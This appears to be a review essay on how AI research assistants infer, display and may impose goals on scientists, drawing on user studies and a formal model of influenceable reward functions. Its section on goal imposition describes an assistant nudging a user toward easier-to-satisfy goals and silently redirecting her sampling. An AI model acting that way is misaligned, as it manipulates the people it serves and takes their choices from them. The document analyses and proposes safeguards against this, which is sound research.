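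De Peuter and colleagues tested their assistant on simulated designers, who planned trips of up to 12 hours in a city with 100 sights. Over 100 rounds, assisted designers produced better trips than unassisted ones and improved them faster. This shows that an assistant can help while it learns a designer's goal, although the researchers drew these designers from a set of models that the assistant knew. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant would disrupt real designers, who can lose their train of thought, or whether it could follow a goal shift, since the simulated designers' preferences apparently never changed during a trip.

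### Showing the goal on screen

A goal statement that stays on screen lets the expert check it when it suits her. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds such a display to a chat interface. After each message, a language model extracts the user's goals and merges them with earlier ones, sometimes replacing a goal that the new message contradicts. It then labels each goal as fulfilled, contradicted or ignored by the assistant's reply. Coloured symbols under the messages show these labels, and users can click them for an explanation. A side panel lists the goals and their history.

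Twenty people used a chat assistant to write an article for two imaginary bosses with conflicting demands, such as informal and formal language. Ten used OnGoal, and the other ten used a plain interface that only listed the goals. The researchers fixed all six goals in advance and turned off the controls for adding or removing them, so the goals could not shift and participants could not correct the list.

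The OnGoal group found the task less demanding. Out of 5, they rated mental demand 2.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, and the effort of reviewing earlier replies 2.0, compared with 3.2. But the display did not increase the number of goals met. By the software's count, replies fulfilled an average of 3.7 of the six goals with OnGoal and 3.8 without it. The OnGoal users still felt that the assistant had met their goals more often. They may have noticed successes that the others missed, or they may have believed this because of the symbols.

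There are signs of both. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after OnGoal pointed out examples in the text. Another felt there was now a right and a wrong answer about their own writing, and described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Participants rated the accuracy of the verdicts at 2.9 out of 5 and that of goal extraction at 4.1. It may therefore be better to show an expert whose goal is still changing the inferred goal, and let her judge whether it has been met.

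Peng and colleagues tested CARE, a system with an editable display of the user's needs. Before proposing a plan, CARE asks a series of questions and records the answers in a "Needs Panel". Users can add, change or delete a need at any time, and CARE then revises the plan. Labels in the plan show which need each part is meant to satisfy. After a goal shift, labels like these could help users find the parts that are out of date.

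Twenty-two people, nearly all of them undergraduate or master's students, planned a trip and a course of learning with both CARE and an ordinary chatbot. Sixteen preferred CARE. Its average rating over five statements was 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the chatbot. Thirteen strongly agreed that its interface helped them organise complex tasks, while one said this of the chatbot. The difference in how well the answers matched people's needs was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Four participants thought CARE asked too many questions.

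These results measure what people liked. The researchers didn't check whether the Needs Panel was accurate, and no experts compared the plans. CARE also differed from the chatbot in its questions, its layout and its use of tables and icons, so we can't tell how much the editable panel contributed to people's preference. Ten participants praised the panel for showing their requirements as they changed, but the study did not include a planned change of goal.

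### Redirecting an agent that is already working

An agent that works for an hour on the wrong goal can waste far more than one bad reply, so researchers have started to build ways to redirect agents partway through. For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first asked eight frequent users of AI research agents to watch one work and say when they would intervene. All eight wanted to steer the agent while it was running. One said he sometimes wanted it to search more broadly instead of getting stuck in details, and sometimes to follow up a key discovery in depth. These requests closely resemble shifts between exploring and confirming.

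The system shows the agent's actions as a running commentary and as a graph of which steps depend on which. The user can stop the agent at any point, quote something it has found and give it a new instruction. The agent then continues with the material it has already collected. This addresses the problem, described earlier, that research agents usually finish searching before they save a draft the user could react to.

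Fifteen frequent users of such agents tried the system and rated it an average of 4.40 out of 5 for flexible steering and 4.80 for making the agent's work transparent. The study didn't compare it with another system, and the researchers tested the accuracy of its answers on standard benchmarks without any user intervention. The study therefore shows that people felt in control, but not whether their interventions improved the results or how well the agent followed a new goal. One participant wanted to delete earlier material from the agent's context and another wanted to edit it, which suggests that a new instruction may not be enough to stop old material from influencing the agent.

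A stop button helps only if users notice that something is wrong, and they may not be able to tell from the agent's searches alone. InterDeepResearch also requires the agent to summarise its progress at milestones. These summaries would be natural places to restate the goal and ask whether it still holds, although the agent doesn't normally wait for a reply.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

Researchers who leave an agent running overnight can check its choices only when they return. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who delegate work this way, and all had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

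Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and why. Each step has a card explaining how it was meant to serve the goal, and the papers, hypotheses and findings link back to the decisions that produced them.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals and reviewed two runs, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. The standard workspace also recorded the directions the agent had set aside, but they were hard to find in a long transcript. With Atlas, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0, and median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Ratings for how well participants could connect the work to their research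 goal improved less, and five of the 14 gave both systems the same score.

Suh and colleagues note that they measured perceptions and did not test whether participants found more errors or did better research. During a week of optional use afterwards, however, one participant concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

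The tree could also help after a goal shift, because it keeps directions that did not suit the old goal but might suit the new one. After seeing that the agent had tested only two of its hypotheses, one participant picked two others for follow-up experiments. But the cards explain each step in terms of the goal the researcher submitted at the start. If reading the results has changed her goal, she has to work out herself which steps are still relevant.

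Some participants wanted to intervene earlier, and one asked for checkpoints before important decisions. It is hard to choose which decisions are important enough. An average run contained about 28 options the agent had deferred or ruled out, so a one-minute question about each would take up a third of the running time. The earlier calculation suggests a more selective rule. If a wrong goal would make the next step waste an hour, a one-minute check is worthwhile once the chance that the goal is wrong exceeds 1 in 60. If the step would waste only two minutes, the agent should carry on unless it thinks the goal is more likely wrong than right.

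## How an assistant can impose its own goals, and how to prevent it

The questions, suggestions and goal statements that help an assistant learn what an expert wants can also change what she wants. She often welcomes this influence. Liao and colleagues found that scientists frequently ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate, and a good colleague makes such proposals without being asked. The influence becomes goal imposition when she hasn't given informed agreement to it, even if the assistant's designers only meant it to be helpful.

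### How an offer becomes a goal

Suppose the assistant asks the geologist whether she wants to map the slope or test the dip, but she has begun to wonder whether the next dune behaves the same way. Neither option fits, so she picks the dip as the closer match, and the assistant records testing the dip as her goal.

A longer menu isn't necessarily neutral either. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) mentions the compromise effect, in which adding an option can make an intermediate one more attractive. A plan with 20 samples may look excessive beside one with 10, but moderate once the assistant adds one with 40. Although a menu can hide some goals, it can also remind experts of goals they would otherwise leave out. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2008 study in which people listing their goals without help often omitted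 objectives that they later recognised as important.

An early suggestion can anchor the user. If the assistant drafts a plan to measure sand strength every five metres, she may change the spacing without asking whether strength is the right thing to measure.

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) describe CoTrace, a program that uses language models to split the goals in a conversation into separate requirements and trace who introduced or influenced each one. They applied it to 638 real conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The chatbots did only 11–26% of the goal-shaping overall, because people usually set the direction. But the chatbots contributed much more of the detail, including 47% of the requirements in data analysis. In research, a detail such as which readings to exclude can determine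 which question the data answer.

People also added requirements of their own in response to the chatbot's work. In a small sample of these, the most common trigger (60%) was a draft or other material the chatbot had supplied. CoTrace can identify an earlier message that may have prompted a requirement, but it can't show whether the user would have thought of the requirement anyway. The study didn't compare early suggestions with late ones, so it doesn't measure anchoring.

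An assistant can also mistake acceptance for endorsement. Suppose it assumes that people accept 80% of suggestions that suit their goal and 20% of those that don't. Starting from even odds, three acceptances in a row would make it 98% sure that it had identified the goal. If people actually accept 60% of the suggestions that don't suit their goal, because they are busy or the suggestion seems harmless, it should be only 70% sure.

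### A feedback loop on the dune

These mistakes become more serious when the assistant learns from actions it suggested. Suppose the geologist is surveying and returns to the wet sand once, only to recheck a reading. The two-goal filter described earlier raises the probability that she is confirming to 0.43. That is enough for the assistant to suggest another sample in the wet sand. She is nearby, so she takes it, and the filter's estimate rises to 0.74. The assistant suggests one more, she agrees, and the estimate reaches 0.89.

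The assistant suggested two of the three samples behind that estimate. If she would have accepted those suggestions equally often under either goal, her acceptances are not evidence of which goal she has, and the estimate should have stayed at about 0.46, when asking her would have been worthwhile. At 0.89, under the losses used in the previous section, the assistant should switch to the new goal without asking.

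By now the wet sand is the best-sampled part of the dune, and the screen shows "Goal: test the dip". The geologist may reasonably decide that she should work on the dip. If someone asked her at the end of the day what her goal was, her answer would match the assistant's estimate, and an accuracy test would count the estimate as correct.

*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes Robin, an AI system that can propose a hypothesis, suggest an experiment, interpret the data and generate the next question from the result. In research on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, Robin proposed making certain retinal cells clear away more debris. After the researchers' first experiments, it recommended sequencing the RNA of treated cells. The sequencing showed increased activity in a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, and Robin later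 identified two more candidate drugs. The researchers were deliberately using Robin to suggest next steps, so this isn't evidence that it imposed its own goals. But a program that inferred the researchers' interests from the experiments they ran would partly be recovering Robin's proposals.

An assistant is less likely to impose its own goals if it accounts for how its suggestions influence the expert's choices, and gives more weight to what the expert does unprompted. The design assistant of De Peuter and colleagues does something similar by assuming that the designer compares each suggestion with an idea of her own. To do this well, an assistant needs a realistic estimate of how often people accept suggestions they don't care about.

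### Which of her goals should count?

Even an assistant that knew exactly how it affected a scientist would need a rule for which of her goals to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem. Carroll and colleagues represent a person as having a different reward function in each "cognitive state", and the AI's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world. They define the AI as having influenced her if her reward functions develop differently than they would have under an *inaction policy*, in which the AI does nothing.

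Suppose the geologist has four hours and spends the first surveying. Left alone, she would then notice the dip and spend three hours testing it. If the assistant suggests studying grain size instead, she will adopt that question for the remaining three hours. The assistant could also keep her surveying by withholding the tools for anything else, although she would then want to test the dip. This table gives invented values for an hour of each kind of work, judged by each goal:

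| Her goal | Hour of surveying | Hour of testing the dip | Hour on grain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Test the dip | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Study grain size | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Work on grain size scores highest under its own goal because the question is easy to make progress on. The total value of each plan depends on which goals count:

| Whose goals count | Keep surveying | Let her test the dip | Suggest grain size |
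|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial goal | **20** | 8 | 11 |
| Her goal at each moment | 11 | 20 | **29** |
| Her final goal | 8 | 17 | **25** |
| The goals she would have had unassisted | 11 | **20** | 8 |

An assistant that serves a user's initial goal holds her to a survey she no longer wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Serving her goal at each moment rewards the assistant for changing her goal to one that is easier to satisfy, even though this approach sounds more respectful. Serving her final goal creates the same incentive and ignores any objection she had before she changed her mind.

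The amount of time left also matters. If persuading her took an hour in which she did nothing useful, the grain-size plan would score 21 by her goal at each moment, just ahead of the 20 for leaving her alone. With only three hours in total, it would score 13 against 15, and the assistant would leave her alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, if influence eventually yields more reward per step, a long enough horizon makes it optimal. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to spend an hour persuading her, but it would be worse at planning a survey, and it might still make an exciting suggestion that pleased her immediately and wasted her afternoon.

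One rule is to judge the assistant's plans by the goals she would have had unassisted, which favour the dip. A stricter rule allows only plans that leave the development of her goals unchanged. Both rules give up on helping her find a better question than she would have found alone. The stricter one could even forbid the assistant to mention a paper that had already explained the dip.

Another option is to choose one goal as the correct one and judge everything by it. The formalism can't determine which goal is correct, so someone has to decide.

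Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing only plans that score at least as high as inaction under every goal the user might come to hold. If the geologist would have tested the dip on her own, the grain-size plan fails because it scores 5 under that goal, while her own plan scores 17. Continuing the survey also fails, with a score of 8. The assistant could still warn her about a faulty sensor, which would help with all three goals. This rule is the safest for the geologist, but in some settings it permits only inaction.

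We can't tell from the numbers whether suggesting grain size was wrong. If grain size explains the dip and she would have needed a month to learn this, the assistant would look like a good colleague, even though the tables could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise show that influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

They also acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to express how a person wants to be influenced. This is a serious gap for research assistants. A scientist may want an assistant to propose hypotheses but not choose between them, and whether she gave informed agreement depends on such preferences.

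### When there was no finished goal to recover

Comparing her goals in this way assumes that each one is complete. Fourati and colleagues argue that in some tasks, what counts as success becomes definite only through interaction. They say interaction may reveal a goal that a person already had but couldn't express, or refine a broad aim into specific criteria. In the strongest case it "constitutes" the goal, meaning that it forms or replaces the standard by which the person judges success. In one of their examples, a scientist is broadly interested in an unfamiliar biological mechanism. An AI system proposes hypotheses and points out anomalies, and the scientist's question about one mechanism becomes a question about another.

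Even if an AI could predict where the scientist would end up, she might not accept being taken straight there. Fourati and colleagues make this point with the example of someone who asks for an image of a modern coffee shop. The AI correctly predicts that after much exploration this person would prefer a warm neighbourhood café, and produces one immediately. The person may reject it, because they have not yet made the comparisons that would have made it appealing.

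This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often research goals form this way. Prediction may also work better in empirical science than in matters of taste. The dip is in the readings whatever the assistant says, so an assistant with the same data could often guess which question the geologist will ask next. It would have much less evidence when her question depends on what she finds interesting.

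If the argument is right even some of the time, an assistant doesn't impose a goal merely by contributing to it. Fourati and colleagues also distinguish a goal that has stopped changing from one that the person endorses. A scientist can settle on a question and still be dissatisfied with it. In the loop on the dune, the assistant's estimate would stabilize whether or not the geologist thought the dip was worth her time.

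The geologist's endorsement at the end isn't a complete safeguard either. If the order in which she sees hypotheses affects which one she endorses, an assistant that chooses the order is partly choosing her goal. Her agreement is fully informed only if she knows the assistant chose the order.

### AI proposes, people endorse

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration*, a November 2026 proposal from researchers at Microsoft, would have AI systems look for evidence of unstated goals and propose candidates. People would revise these and decide which ones should guide the assistant. Each stored goal would include a record of whether a person or the system wrote it and how it had changed, and an inferred goal would not automatically have the same status as an endorsed one. In the dune example, "test the dip (inferred from three samples, two of them suggested)" would remain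 a candidate until the geologist approved it.

The researchers recognise that asking people to approve every change would burden them, and that exploratory work may need goals that stay deliberately provisional. They also warn that employers could use a store of goals to define and monitor what people pursue. They did not test the system, so it is unknown whether people would examine the proposed goals or simply approve them.

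In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI writes the goals and people cannot revise them. They asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The other half retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had written from their reflections.

The AI-written goals were better formed, averaging 4.69 on a five-point scale for qualities such as being specific and measurable, compared with 3.70 for self-written goals. But people felt less committed to the AI-written goals and rated their ownership of them at only 4.19 out of 7, compared with 6.22 for self-written goals. Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

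Chi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ownership. It accounted for most or all of the gap in commitment, but only about 32% of the gap in action, with a wide margin of error. They measured ownership but did not vary it independently, so other causes are possible. For example, people who wrote their own goals may have chosen things they were already about to do. The researchers excluded anyone who had already set New Year's resolutions, but that would not remove every such case.

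The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little general confidence in their abilities. Giving more fully written goals to users who seem least sure of themselves could therefore backfire. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and the AI suggest revisions, and that the software include the question "Does this feel like your goal?" They did not test this approach. They cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots helped people improve their goals but did not make people more committed to those goals.

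These participants were setting personal goals that they had to carry out themselves. Scientists often work on questions that came from a supervisor or a funder, and may come to care about them deeply. But if a scientist doesn't care about an AI-written question, her low motivation might not stop the project as it would have stopped a personal resolution, because an agent can still spend a week answering the question.

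### What scientists want to keep under human control

In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built Asta, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 American scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many welcomed help with time-consuming work such as writing code, processing large datasets and documenting procedures. They wanted to be able to check an agent's methods as well as its answers, including which sources it had left out and which files it had opened. They also wanted it to be clear who was responsible for the findings. Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents do and how.

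The scientists interviewed set different limits on AI use. One biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results (EconoTimes, *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, 2026). An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Ai2 described the study as exploratory, and the participants came from a network formed through its earlier survey work, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

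A fixed rule such as "humans choose the question, AI does the analysis" would probably not suit everyone. It would be too restrictive for a scientist who wants help finding a question and too permissive for one who is still learning to analyse data. An assistant could instead let each scientist choose which decisions to keep for herself, and let her change that choice as the work proceeds.

### Should an assistant correct a biased scientist?

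Several scientists whom Ai2 interviewed worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. An assistant that faithfully served a biased goal would do the same, and this is the best argument for letting it intervene. Many geoscientists in the 2023 dune study failed to reject a false hypothesis, which suggests that such help could be useful.

However, an assistant can't easily tell bias from good practice. A geologist may return to a place where her hypothesis fits because she knows what the reading should be there and can check her instrument against it. Suppose that among 100 scientists who keep sampling in such places, 20 are protecting their hypothesis and 80 have a good reason. If the assistant warns 80% of the first group and 30% of the second, 16 warnings will be correct and 24 will be mistaken. This bias was also rare in the 2021 version of the dune study,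 which is another reason for caution.

The assistant's own standard of good research may also be wrong. According to Ai2, some hypotheses that its AutoDiscovery system proposed to researchers at Providence looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. An assistant that judged questions by statistical surprise could have steered the researchers towards those hypotheses. An assistant that always insisted on a hypothesis before looking at the data would have discouraged the open-ended plotting that revealed the gorilla to Yanai and Lercher's students.

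If the assistant suspects that the geologist is biased, it could tell her, "You have no readings above 3% moisture, where the two hypotheses differ." She can check this statement, and it is useful whether or not she is biased. If she has a good reason to ignore it, she loses only a few seconds. If the assistant instead moved her next sample to the wet sand without telling her, it might collect better data, but it would be acting on a goal she hadn't agreed to. She would also have no chance to explain why it was wrong.

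When a mistake could hurt someone, a warning may not be enough, and a laboratory may reasonably require a second person to approve the work. The people responsible for the laboratory should decide whether to require this, and they can state the rule openly. Such a rule doesn't permit an assistant to redirect a scientist whenever it disagrees with her.

### What each safeguard can detect

Safeguards against goal imposition provide different kinds of evidence:

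| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who proposed each goal | Goals that began as the assistant's suggestion | Influence through drafts, omissions or the order of options |
| Offering alternatives | A weakly held goal, or a preference for whatever comes first | Goals missing from every list |
| Delaying suggestions | A change between her own first statement and her later goal | Whether the change was an improvement |
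| Comparing with unassisted work | Influence by any route, across a group | Which individuals the assistant influenced |

A record of who proposed each goal takes little effort to keep, and scientists can inspect it while they work. It would have exposed the loop on the dune by showing that the assistant had proposed two of the three samples. CoTrace is an attempt to extend such records to indirect influence. Kim and colleagues report that when ten people saw its analysis of their own conversations, their views of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. Participants generally thought the analysis matched their experience, but some may have adjusted their memories to fit it, so a display meant to reveal anchoring could also cause it.

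The assistant learns most from offering alternatives when it randomizes their order. If the geologist would choose the dip wherever it appeared on the list, her choice is better evidence of what she wants. But one person makes too few choices to reveal a moderate bias toward the first option. If people picked the first of two equally good options 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% threshold. A field team could not easily collect that many, though a company with many users could.

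The assistant could ask the geologist to write down her goal, or "I don't know yet", before it shows any ideas. It would then have a starting point that it hadn't influenced. If she later switched to grain size, both of them could see that the change followed a suggestion, and she could say whether she still wanted it. The delay should apply to proposed goals but not to warnings, since she may urgently need to know about something like a fault in her instrument. This method works only once, because everything she writes after the first suggestion may reflect what she has read.

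Comparison with unassisted work is the practical counterpart of the inaction policy. Researchers would randomly assign scientists to work with or without the assistant, then compare the questions they ended up pursuing. This could reveal effects that no individual would notice, such as many scientists converging on the same few questions. If 30% of unassisted geologists and 50% of assisted ones ended up studying grain size, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 186 people, compared with 108 in the 2023 dune study.

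A difference between the groups would not show whether the assistant had helped. The extra geologists might have adopted grain size because it was the better question, or because the assistant mentioned it first. To tell these apart, researchers could show the assisted group what the unassisted group had chosen to study, explain that the assistant had affected their choices, and ask whether they still endorsed their own. Keeping a question after learning of the assistant's influence would be much closer to informed agreement than clicking "accept". Independent experts could also judge the questions without knowing which group had produced them.
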